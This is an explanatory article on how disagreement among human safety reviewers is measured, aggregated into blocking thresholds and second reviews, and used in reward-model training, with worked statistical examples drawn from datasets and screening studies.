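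| Share of items that are unsafe, by score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Second reviewer | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

The second reviewer's 1, 2 and 3 all mean the same thing, so a developer who treats a 3 as worse than a 1 is mistaking noise for a real difference. Mishra and colleagues found that ordinary rank correlation closely follows their first measure but largely fails to detect this problem.

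Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to safety scores for AI-generated images. When compared with experts, Latinx and East Asian reviewer groups had the lowest monotonic precision, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups. When compared with the rest of the crowd, Black reviewer groups scored lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines may cover harms to marginalized groups that the crowd's collective judgement misses.

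As with reliability scores, a group may therefore score low simply because it disagrees with whoever supplied the reference. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups and instead propose selecting the most responsive raters within every group. This keeps each group on the panel, but when the crowd supplies the reference, it favours the members of each group who agree most with the crowd.

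Rankings avoid the problem of reviewers using the scale differently. The two pharmacists' different scores become the same ranking, and no one has to decide what a 3 means. But a ranking doesn't show whether any of the answers is dangerous. A separate flag does, though reviewers may disagree about a flag only because some are stricter than others. Strictness can't explain why reviewers would rank B and C in opposite orders.

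### Which prompts and people predict disagreement

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for borderline cases when they built the *PLURIHARMS* dataset. They started with 5,692 prompts and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly harmful. From these they selected 150, most of them in the middle of the range. One hundred people in the United States then rated all 150 from 0 to 100. The raters were given a question about the weather as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100, and otherwise followed their own values. Because they rated prompts rather than responses, the results concern what people consider dangerous to ask, which may differ from what they consider dangerous to answer.

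Ratings varied most for prompts that Li and colleagues had designed to be moderately to highly harmful. One example is a question about which objects academic papers most often document in cases of self-harm, which a researcher, a worried parent or a person in danger could ask. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since ratings that average close to 0 or 100 have little room to vary. The dataset also over-represents borderline prompts, so it can't show how common disagreement is in ordinary use.

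Li and colleagues then looked for features that predict a rating, and found that features of the prompt explained 27% of the variation. Child harm, self-harm and crime were associated with higher ratings, and psychological and social harm with lower ones. But a feature that raises everyone's rating predicts how harmful a prompt seems, and doesn't explain why people disagree about it.

Differences between raters are more relevant to disagreement, but they explained much less of the variation in ratings. Raters with more experience of online abuse or heavier use of social media gave higher ratings, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Such traits explained 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Some traits also changed how much weight raters gave to particular harms. Political affiliation, for instance, slightly affected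 how much child harm raised a rating. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation is between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Even so, a panel picked by demographic quotas would probably capture only a small part of the disagreement.

A person's own past ratings are a better guide. Li and colleagues gave language models 100 of the rated prompts as examples and asked them to predict ratings for the other 50.

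| What GPT-4.1 received | Average error, on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26 |
| The crowd's average ratings | 25 |
| A summary of the person's values, written from their ratings | 23 |
| The person's own ratings | 20 |

GPT-5 did about as well with the person's own ratings, while random guessing gave an error of 39. Despite the inconsistencies that Ghafouri and colleagues found in the same dataset, the gain from knowing the individual suggests that people have stable habits of judgement, which averaging discards.

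Li and colleagues think the models learned how each person weighs different harms. A simpler possible explanation is that the models learned who tends to give high ratings and who tends to give low ones, which would improve predictions of ratings but not of rankings. Comparing these results with predictions based only on each person's average rating would help separate the two explanations.

### Why agreement varies from one AI model to another

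The responses themselves can also affect how much reviewers agree. For Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, 26 red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) wrote 726 prompts about crime, disinformation and unethical acts. Half the prompts included an image. Four models answered every prompt, and 17 annotators scored the 2,904 responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them. Van Doren and Ford measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

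α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when reviewers agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.80 overall, but it varied by model, with 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.79 for Qwen VL Plus, 0.69 for Pixtral 12B and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

Van Doren and Ford attribute Claude's low figure to refusals. More than half of the disagreements about Claude concerned whether it had flatly refused or had given a harmless answer, a distinction that matters little for safety. The follow-up study, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), casts doubt on this explanation. It tested four newer models on the same prompts and published the ratings for all eight models. The last column below, calculated from those counts, gives the share of ratings above 1 that were only 2, "mildly harmful".

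| Model | Alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Ratings marked as flat refusals | "Mildly harmful" share of ratings above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.95 | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen Omni | 0.91 | 0.87 | 40% | 21% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.86 | 0.84 | 31% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 2% | 14% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 13% | 46% |
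| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 0.93 | under 1% | 52% |

Borderline responses seem to explain low agreement better than refusals do. The three models with the lowest alphas are the ones for which about half the ratings above 1 were only "mildly harmful". Annotators had few plainly harmful responses to agree about and many near the line between 1 and 2. Refusals can't be the main reason for low agreement, because GPT-4o refused most often and has the highest alpha, while GPT-5 almost never refused and has the lowest. (Ford and colleagues describe the Claude models as refusing the most, but their counts contradict this.)

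Alpha also falls when almost all the ratings are the same, even if reviewers disagree no more often. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 responses from each of two models and disagree on 10 responses for each model. For the first model, they agree that 45 responses are harmful and 45 are harmless, so alpha is 0.80. For the second, they agree that 2 are harmful and 88 are harmless, and alpha is 0.24 because chance would produce nearly as much agreement.

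Gwet's AC2 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.80 for the first model and 0.89 for the second. For the second model, the reviewers agreed on only 2 of the 12 responses that at least one of them called harmful, and neither figure shows this. Harmful responses are usually rare in safety reviews, so that count is worth reporting alongside any measure of agreement.

Ford and colleagues conclude that some models' responses are inherently ambiguous, and that random noise and annotator error don't explain the pattern. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, which is consistent with ambiguity but also with careless choices between 1 and 2. Only repeated ratings could distinguish the two explanations. The figures also depend on how they are calculated. Alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5 is 0.53 in the first paper and 0.28 in the second, although both count 47,408 ratings for the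 older models.

### Whether experts see hazards that others miss

In DICES, in-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations as the crowd, with one expert giving each label and a pool of five checking it. The expert label conflicted with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in about 105 of these conflicts, while the reverse happened in about 14. If both sides were making random mistakes at similar rates, the conflicts should be much more evenly divided. The crowd called fewer conversations unsafe even though a rater needed only one "yes" in 16 questions to do so.

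This supports the idea that experts catch more, but it doesn't prove that the extra cases were dangerous. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they know what the policy forbids. Some of the 105 conversations may have broken a rule about political views or brands without putting anyone at risk. Nobody checked whether the responses would have hurt a user.

A majority label of "safe" can also hide many objections. If 45 of the 104 raters object to a conversation and the others call it safe, the label is still "safe". A sizeable minority may have noticed many of the hazards that the experts caught, as happened with the double dose in the split panel. The individual ratings are public, so anyone can check this.

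Expertise helps more when reviewers disagree about a fact, such as the contents of a sachet, than when they disagree about how much risk to accept. Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work in which expert labels often failed to settle a crowd's disagreements and added new ones that reflected professional perspectives. They interpret the dispute among the psychiatrists in their own study the same way, and argue that averaging can't settle it. Four pharmacists who agree about an ingredient might still disagree about whether a chatbot should recommend any medicine to a stranger.

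### Would better guidelines remove the disagreement?

A sceptic could reply that most of this disagreement comes from vague instructions. If a form asks whether something is "harmful" without saying to whom, how badly or how likely, careful people will interpret the question differently, and their different ratings will look like a clash of values. On this view, a developer should write better guidelines before building statistical models of disagreement.

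A good deal of evidence supports this view. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators scored images separately for harm to themselves and harm to others. They gave lower scores for harm to themselves, and the gap was larger for men than for women and for White annotators than for others. A form with a single question about "harm" could mix the two judgments, much as a single ranking would have in OpenAI's study. The red-teaming scale has a similar weakness. It defines "mildly harmful" as a negligible impact and "not at all harmful" as none, and annotators in the second study disagreed most often between those two levels.

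The largest studies also can't show how much disagreement would remain under good guidelines. Mishra and colleagues distinguish raters who apply prescribed rules from raters who give their own view. Raters in PluriHarms were told to use their own values, and DICES was designed to capture different perspectives. Both invited disagreement, so their results don't show how much reviewers would disagree if they were all trying to apply one detailed policy. Aroyo and colleagues themselves say that separating sincere differences from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items needs more work.

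Oesterling and colleagues offer a way to find gaps in a policy. They listed 483 concepts that matter for safety, such as ammunition, and used a program to mark which ones appear in each text. For each annotator, they then fit a simple model that assumes a text is safe unless it contains concepts that person tends to object to. Comparing these models shows where annotators apply different rules, without asking them to explain their judgments. If they disagree about changing the subject, as in the earlier example, the policy probably needs a sentence about it.

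The models predicted AI annotators' labels with more than 80% accuracy, though AI annotators may follow simpler rules than people do. The method also needs many labels from each person, so it suits DICES but would be almost useless for nine people who had each ranked four flu answers.

However, clearer wording can't do everything the sceptic hopes. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes this rule precise has to decide whose idea of freedom counts. The reviewers may then agree, but only because the person who wrote the guideline has settled the dispute for them. It may be legitimate for a developer to decide this, but the reviewers' agreement is not evidence that the public shares the developer's view. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed even with a shared rubric.

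Guidelines also can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. Suppose the guidelines for the flu question defined a response as unsafe if following it would mean taking more than the maximum dose of any medicine. All nine reviewers would probably accept this clear rule, but the five who don't know what is in the sachet would still rank B second. A worse rule could even remove the warning that the pharmacists' disagreement provides. If reviewers had to check each recommended dose against that product's own label, B would pass because each product is within its limit, and pharmacists who followed the rule exactly would have to agree with everyone else.

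A developer can measure how much the wording of the instructions matters by randomly giving half of a large group of reviewers the old instructions and the other half the new ones, then having everyone judge the same responses. If the reviewers with the new instructions disagree less, the old wording probably caused some of the disagreement. The responses should include some with known hazards, to check that these reviewers don't agree more just because they miss the same hazards.

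## Deciding what to do with a disputed risky response

A ranking only compares responses with each other, so the safest of four may still be dangerous and the riskiest may be harmless. Scores fitted to rankings have the same limitation. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of its predictions, and no particular score marks the line between safe and unsafe. Reviewers may also find some qualities unnatural to rank. In pilot studies for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), annotators struggled to rank one reasonable chatbot reply above another, so the final form asked only whether each reply was reasonable.

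Under voting theory's veto rule, each voter names the worst option, and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) notes that with n voters and m options, an option can't win if more than n/m voters rank it last. With nine reviewers and four responses, three last-place rankings are enough to rule out a response, so B can't win. But the veto rule always picks a winner, even if all four responses are dangerous. A developer needs a rule that can reject all four responses or none, which requires flags.

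### Six rules applied to response B

Suppose again that all nine reviewers flag D, the four pharmacists also flag B, and nobody flags A or C. Any sensible rule will stop D and allow A and C, so the choice of rule matters only for B, the double dose.

| Rule | What happens to B | What the rule assumes about costs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: block at five flags | Allowed | Missing a harm is no worse than blocking a harmless answer |
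| Any single flag | Blocked | Missing a harm is far worse |
| Threshold: block at three flags, for example | Blocked | Missing a harm is worse, by a ratio that depends on the threshold |
| Pessimistic quantile of severity | Blocked | Missing a harm is worse, and the most worried reviewers may be right |
| Specialist's veto | Blocked | Missing a harm in the specialist's field is worse than an occasional needless block |
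| Referral to further review | Held until someone checks the packet | Either mistake costs more than a second look |

The quantile rule needs severity ratings. Suppose the five non-pharmacists rate B at 1 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (completely harmful), and the four pharmacists rate it at 4. The mean is 2.3 and the median is 1, so a developer who blocks responses at 3 or above would allow B on either measure. The 80th percentile, the eighth of the nine ratings in increasing order, is 4, so the quantile rule blocks B. With nine reviewers, the rule blocks a response when at least two reviewers rate it 3 or higher, which makes it another form of flag threshold. It works only if reviewers mean the same thing by a 3.

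A specialist's veto requires the developer to decide in advance who counts as a specialist, and on which topics. For hate speech, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) recommends including annotators from the communities the content targets, because a majority vote discards their judgements when they are a minority of the raters. It also recommends fair pay, content warnings and mental-health support, so that this work doesn't place the greatest burden on the people the content harms.

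Specialists may also disagree. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and the differences were consistent. Giving each of them a veto would in practice enforce the strictest one's standard. Specialists may agree more when they answer a narrower question with a structured rubric. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who used such a rubric to rate conversations about suicide risk mostly agreed.

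### How many flags should it take?

The right threshold depends on how often reviewers flag harmless responses, how often they flag harmful ones, and how bad each mistake is. Suppose nine reviewers judge independently. Each wrongly flags a harmless response 5% of the time, and 40% of qualified reviewers would object to a harmful one. The last two columns of this table show the expected results at those rates for 1,000 responses, of which 10 are harmful.

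| Flags needed to block | Chance of blocking a harmless response | Chance of blocking a harmful response | Harmless responses blocked, of 990 | Harmful responses blocked, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% | 366 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 7% | 93% | 70 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 77% | 8 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 0.06% | 52% | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| 5 (majority) | 0.003% | 27% | 0.03 | 2.7 |

A majority vote almost never blocks a harmless response, but it lets through nearly three quarters of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold from three flags to two catches 1.6 more harmful responses and blocks 62 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile if missing a harmful response is at least 39 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Lowering it again to one flag is worthwhile only if missing a harmful response is more than about 490 times as bad. A majority vote is better than a four-flag threshold only if blocking a harmless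 response is at least four times as bad as missing a harmful one, which few people would accept for a question about medicines.

These ratios depend on how common harmful responses are. If one in ten were harmful instead of one in a hundred, the single-flag rule would make sense at a ratio of about 44.

The same assumptions give the chance that a particular response is harmful. Let h be the share of responses that are harmful, d the chance that a reviewer flags a harmful response, and f the chance that a reviewer flags a harmless one. If k of n reviewers flag a response, then:

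odds that it is harmful = h/(1 − h) × (d/f)^k × ((1 − d)/(1 − f))^(n − k)

Here each flag multiplies the odds of harm by 8, and each reviewer who doesn't flag the response multiplies them by 0.63. The chance of harm is about 2.5% after two flags, 25% after three and 81% after four.

*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple rule for large groups, which is to set the share of votes needed between the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. In this example, the threshold should be between 5% and 40%, which is less than a majority. Adding reviewers makes a majority vote worse, because the share of reviewers who flag a harmful response settles near 40%. With 99 reviewers, a majority would flag a harmful response only about 2% of the time, whereas a threshold of 20 flags would almost never be wrong.

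Marshall and colleagues also find that low thresholds suit cases in which harm is rare or false alarms have serious consequences. Sensible reviewers in these cases flag only when they are fairly sure, so fewer than half of them flag a real harm. A developer who tells reviewers not to flag lightly should therefore require fewer flags.

Breast cancer screening provides real data, because doctors eventually learn which patients had cancer. Wolf, Krause and colleagues used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists (*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, 2015). On average, a single radiologist caught 76% of the cancers and raised a false alarm on 34% of the healthy cases. With the threshold tuned on half of the mammograms and tested on the rest, groups of five caught 86% of the cancers with about the same rate of false alarms. When the threshold was tuned to reduce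 false alarms instead, groups of five cut them to 23% and caught about as many cancers as one radiologist. The gains levelled off at around nine radiologists.

If the radiologists had made independent mistakes at those average rates, a majority vote of five would have done better on both counts, catching 91% of cancers with false alarms on 21% of healthy cases. But some mammograms are hard for everyone, and pooling opinions doesn't help much with those.

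### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The table above can be badly wrong if reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose reviewers still flag 40% of harmful responses on average, but each reviewer flags the obvious half 80% of the time and nobody recognises the other half as harmful. Suppose also that one in ten harmless responses looks alarming and each reviewer flags these half the time, while nobody flags the other harmless responses.

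| Flags needed | Harmless blocked: independent errors | Harmless blocked: shared errors | Harmful blocked: independent errors | Harmful blocked: shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 10% | 99% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9% | 77% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 5% | 27% | 49% |

Lowering the threshold now catches hardly any more harm, because no reviewer sees the hidden half. Three flags are also much weaker evidence than before, since the three-flag rule blocks 9% of harmless responses instead of 0.8%.

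Misses caused by a lack of knowledge will also repeat across prompts. Suppose 40% of the available reviewers know what is in cold remedies. About 23% of nine-person panels will have fewer than three of these reviewers, and under a three-flag rule those panels will miss every hidden double dose. A developer can prevent this by putting at least three pharmacists on every panel that judges responses about medicines.

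Using AI models as extra reviewers adds less independent evidence than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, then:

effective number of independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Samples of ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. However, Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make would not have counted as an error. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026)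 found a similar problem with a different set of ten AI judges, which were worth 3.5 independent judges.

A low veto threshold can help a panel of overly agreeable models a little. In *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check AI-written feedback on students' programs. A majority vote rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four models voted against it raised this to 31%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. However, Jain and colleagues needed feedback that people had already labelled to choose the threshold of four.

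### Sending disputed responses to a second review

Referral separates the decision to look again from the decision to block. Suppose two flags in the independent example send a response to a specialist, who judges it correctly 95% of the time regardless of what the panel missed. Of the 1,000 responses, 10 are harmful. The specialist reviews 80 responses and blocks 8.8 of the harmful ones and 3.5 harmless ones. Blocking directly at three flags avoids those 80 extra reviews, but it catches only 7.7 harmful responses and blocks 8 harmless ones.

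In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either sees anything suspicious, they discuss it and consult a third if they can't agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women. About 10% of the cases went to discussion, and 4% of the women came back for tests, which found 3,024 cancers. For 697 of these cancers (23%), only one of the two radiologists had flagged the mammogram.

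Most cases flagged by only one of the two radiologists were false alarms. The radiologists disagreed on 35,818 cases, and about one in 51 of these led to a cancer diagnosis. Recalling all these women would have caused much needless worry and testing, but recalling none of them would have missed nearly a quarter of the cancers found. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports a higher rate in a smaller clinic's data, with 40 cancers in 815 disputed cases, about one in 20.

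The second review is sometimes wrong too. Women whose cases the Norwegian radiologists discussed and dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of being diagnosed with cancer before their next screening as women whom neither radiologist had flagged. A developer who overrules a flag should therefore record the flag and reconsider the response if reviewers flag more like it or users report harm.

The outcome also depends on what triggers a second review and how disagreements are resolved. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), a second annotator checked a video only after the first had called it harmful, and a third settled disputes. This kind of review can't catch harm that the first annotator misses. Where annotators differed widely on how harmful a video was, its severity was recorded as "medium", which could be a rating nobody had chosen. A similar compromise for B might allow the answer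 with a general warning to read the label, even though the pharmacists object to the specific combination of medicines.

### Putting a price on each mistake

All these rules depend on the cost of a mistake, which somebody has to estimate. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, released in October, tried to do this for 15,000 questions. A correct answer earns a model 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and refusing a question that it could have answered costs C points. If p is the chance that the answer is correct, answering is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average, so the model should answer when:

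p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

Lei and colleagues set C at 2 and gave each question its own L. One question asks how to treat a woman's hand tremors without giving enough information to choose a drug. Its L is 14.56, so by this formula a model would need to be at least 81% sure of an answer.

To estimate L, Lei and colleagues had AI judges choose, from four questions at a time, the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. Two models judged each set, and up to three more joined if the first two disagreed. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices and converted the scores into values of L, which ranged from 0.07 to 105.

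Separately, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of choice for 1,500 of the questions. Lei and colleagues fitted separate rankings to the human and AI judgements instead of merging them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The agreement went beyond differences between broad subjects, such as medicine and trivia. When the researchers shuffled the AI scores among questions from the same source, none of 9,999 shuffles matched the human ranking as well as the original scores did.

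This supports using pooled AI judgements to rank mistakes roughly by how much they matter, for instance to decide which kinds of question need a low flag threshold. It gives less support for the exact costs, because the choices determine only the ratios between them. Lei and colleagues fixed the scale themselves by setting the median at 2, partly because people tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains.

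That choice can determine whether the developer should release a response. Suppose a response to the tremor question gets three flags in the independent example, so there is a 75% chance that it is harmless. If the developer uses this as p, it should withhold the response, because 75% is below the required confidence of 81%. If the median cost were 1 instead of 2, L would fall to 7.28 and the required confidence to 64%, so the developer should release the response.

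The pooled ranking also hides disagreement among the people who produced it. Lei and colleagues say that the students often disagreed about the same potential harm, and that agreement with the AI ranking rose as more students' choices were pooled. A few students can't represent patients or the public. Everyone judged how much a wrong answer to a question would matter, so a developer can't use the results to determine whether a particular answer, such as B, is wrong.

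### Over-sensitive and strategic reviewers

The main objection to letting a minority block a response is that it gives the most power to whoever objects most. Under the single-flag rule, the reviewer who flagged all four answers about beef would have blocked all four. Even under a three-flag rule with independent reviewers, one person who flags everything raises the share of harmless responses blocked from 0.8% to 6%, and two such people raise it to 30%. Such reviewers could be anxious or careless, or they could be trying to keep a topic off the chatbot.

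Ignoring minorities would solve this problem, but it would also mean ignoring the pharmacists. *RoPoLL* (2026) studies how to combine scores from a panel of AI judges accurately when some judges are faulty or hostile. It shows that this is possible only while such judges are a minority, because a hostile majority can imitate any result. But if a rule uses only the number of flags and withstands four saboteurs out of nine, it will also overrule four pharmacists. To tell the two groups apart, a developer needs information beyond the count.

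A developer can require reviewers to explain in writing, for every flag, what the harm is and how it would happen. The pharmacists' flags would meet this requirement, but the flags on all four beef answers would not. A determined saboteur could still invent plausible reasons, but each false one would take effort and leave a record.

Audits can find reviewers who flag too much. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the share of patients recalled ranged from 1.4% to 7.9% across pairs of radiologists. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, since one pair had read only 118 cases. At the overall recall rate of 4.4%, that pair would recall about five patients, and a few more or fewer would change its rate a lot. An audit therefore needs many judgements from each reviewer, preferably with all reviewers judging the same responses.

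*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) separates each rater's strictness from the severity of the comment, much as Homan and colleagues' model does. This helps identify raters who are strict about everything, but pharmacists who correctly flag hidden double doses would also look strict. The audit should therefore include responses that someone has already checked against the packets.

The other objection is that low thresholds produce needless refusals, which can also do harm. A person with flu who gets no answer may take the sachet and the tablets anyway. In UtilityBench, how models compare depends on the penalty for a needless refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly but refused only 62% of those that called for a refusal, while Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and refused 92%. Gemini scored higher when the penalty was 2 points, but Sol's relative position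 improved as the penalty rose.

A system can block one response and still answer the user. In the flu case, blocking B and D leaves A, which all nine reviewers put first, so the user loses almost nothing from caution about B. If four responses are all harmless and reviewers' mistakes are independent, even the single-flag rule blocks all four only about 2% of the time. The user loses much more when no acceptable alternative remains, or when one reviewer objects to the whole topic.

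Developers can also set different thresholds for different harms. For overdoses, a single flag with a checkable reason could send the response to a pharmacist. For rudeness or political slant, where reviewers are expressing a preference and blocking an acceptable response may do more harm than missing a bad one, requiring a majority might be fairer. Developers need to settle the categories before anyone sees the flags, or they could choose whichever threshold gives the answer they want. Raising a threshold can change the results a great deal. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), requiring all three annotators to agree, instead of two, cut the number of posts counted as scams from 148 to 34.

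## Training a model on disputed rankings

Training affects every later answer a model gives. It usually starts by turning reviewers' rankings into pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes two common methods. OpenAI split each ranking into all its possible pairs when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, while many academic studies keep only the best and worst responses to each prompt.

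### One score for each response

Splitting the nine flu rankings gives 54 pairs. The pairs no longer show who made them, so a pharmacist who ranked B last leaves three votes against B that could have come from three people. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives each response a single score. A never loses, so its score rises as far as training allows. For the other three responses, the best-fitting scores predict these choices:

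| Pair | Share of the panel | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 56% | 38% |
| B over D | 56% | 73% |
| C over D | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points. The scores imply that most people prefer C to B, although most of the panel chose B. They also imply that nearly a fifth of people would call whisky safer than rest and fluids, although nobody on the panel did.

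The scores put the responses in the Borda order, ACBD, as training on every vote generally does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for a model that can give each response any score, provided that every pair appears equally often and training slightly penalizes large scores. The proof is short. At the best fit, every response X satisfies:

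sum over Y of (share who prefer X to Y) = sum over Y of 1 / (1 + e^(r(Y) − r(X))) + (a small constant × r(X))

Both sums count X as tied with itself, so the left side is X's Borda score on a different scale. The right side is an increasing function of r(X), and the function is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore gets a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as the reviewer's occupation. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Under Borda, their mild preference counts regardless of how much the information would help the other students. More comparisons wouldn't solve this, because no method can always recover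 the average benefit of a response from comparisons alone. The flu rankings also don't record how much worse liver damage is than a dull answer.

Reviewers can also gain from ranking insincerely under Borda. If four of the five reviewers who rank ABCD submitted ABDC instead, C's total would fall from 13 to 9, below B's 10.

### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, the alternative that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

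P(A preferred to B) = N((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here N(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The other, categorical version assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list.

The categorical version can fit the split panel exactly. It reproduces all six vote counts if A always scores 4, C always scores 2, D always scores 1, and B scores 3 with probability 5/9 and 0 with probability 4/9. A cautious developer can rank responses by a low percentile of their scores instead of the mean. At any percentile below the 44th, B scores 0 and the order becomes ACDB, which is the pharmacists' ranking. The model's data don't identify the pharmacists, so the result would be the same if four careless reviewers had ranked B last.

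The method still doesn't capture how a reviewer's opinions of different responses are related, because it draws the two scores in a pair independently. Suppose someone improves B's layout slightly and all nine reviewers prefer the new version. If both versions keep B's two-part distribution, with the new one scoring slightly higher in each part, the model predicts that only 75% of people would prefer the new version.

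In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested cautious scoring on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. They trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful response in half the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The training data didn't show which criterion people had used for each pair. For each jailbreak prompt, the researchers checked whether the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

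| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both kinds, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both kinds, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from the cautious percentile, since the categorical model did worse than the ordinary one when it used the mean. The spread also showed that the data mixed two questions. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, but 89% and 77% for the two halves.

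This is encouraging but indirect evidence about safety panels. Siththaranjan and colleagues created the disagreement by combining two labelling tasks, and they tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them. As they point out, a developer who knows which question each label answers can train separate models for helpfulness and harm. Their method is more useful when nobody recorded why reviewers differed.

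### Giving disputed prompts a different weight

MallowsPO, the training method that Chen and colleagues built on the Mallows model, adjusts for how much people disagree about a prompt as a whole. It splits the reward into two factors:

reward(prompt, response) = dispersion factor(prompt) × scaled reward(response, given the prompt)

The scaled reward comes from the response's rank in the central ranking. Nobody has to compute that ranking, because the method, like DPO, infers the reward from the language model's own probabilities. Let g be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the winner relative to the loser, multiplied by a constant. For each pair, the two methods minimize:

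DPO loss = log(1 + e^(−g))

MallowsPO loss = log(1 + e^(−w × g)), with w = −2 log φ(prompt)

When φ is about 0.61, w is 1 and the two losses are the same. When φ is 0.1, w is 4.6, and when φ is 0.9, w is 0.21. At the start of training, a pair from a prompt with a φ of 0.9 therefore produces a gradient about a fifth as large as it would under DPO. This version measures distance by squared rank differences. A second version uses the Kendall distance and replaces the logistic curve with the Mallows probability of ordering a pair correctly.

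Chen and colleagues estimate the φ in this formula from the entropy of the language model's output, rather than from reviewers. Entropy is high when many different next words are likely. They average it over the winning and losing responses, convert it to a weight, and rescale the weights to average 1 across the dataset. The weight is high for a question about the capital of Kentucky and low for one about getting over a fear. The estimate matched the true dispersion in simulated rankings, but that can't show whether it tracks disagreement among people.

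There are good reasons to doubt that a model's uncertainty reflects disagreement among reviewers. A model may be unsure of its next word because there are many ways to phrase advice that everyone accepts. It may also write the double-dose advice with little uncertainty, because it has seen plenty of similar advice, even though four pharmacists object. The weight would then be high, and training would push the model strongly towards whichever response the label favours.

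Estimating φ from the reviewers would fix only part of this, because the split and scattered panels would still get the same weight. With squared rank differences, both panels have a fitted φ of about 0.63, which gives a weight of 0.92.

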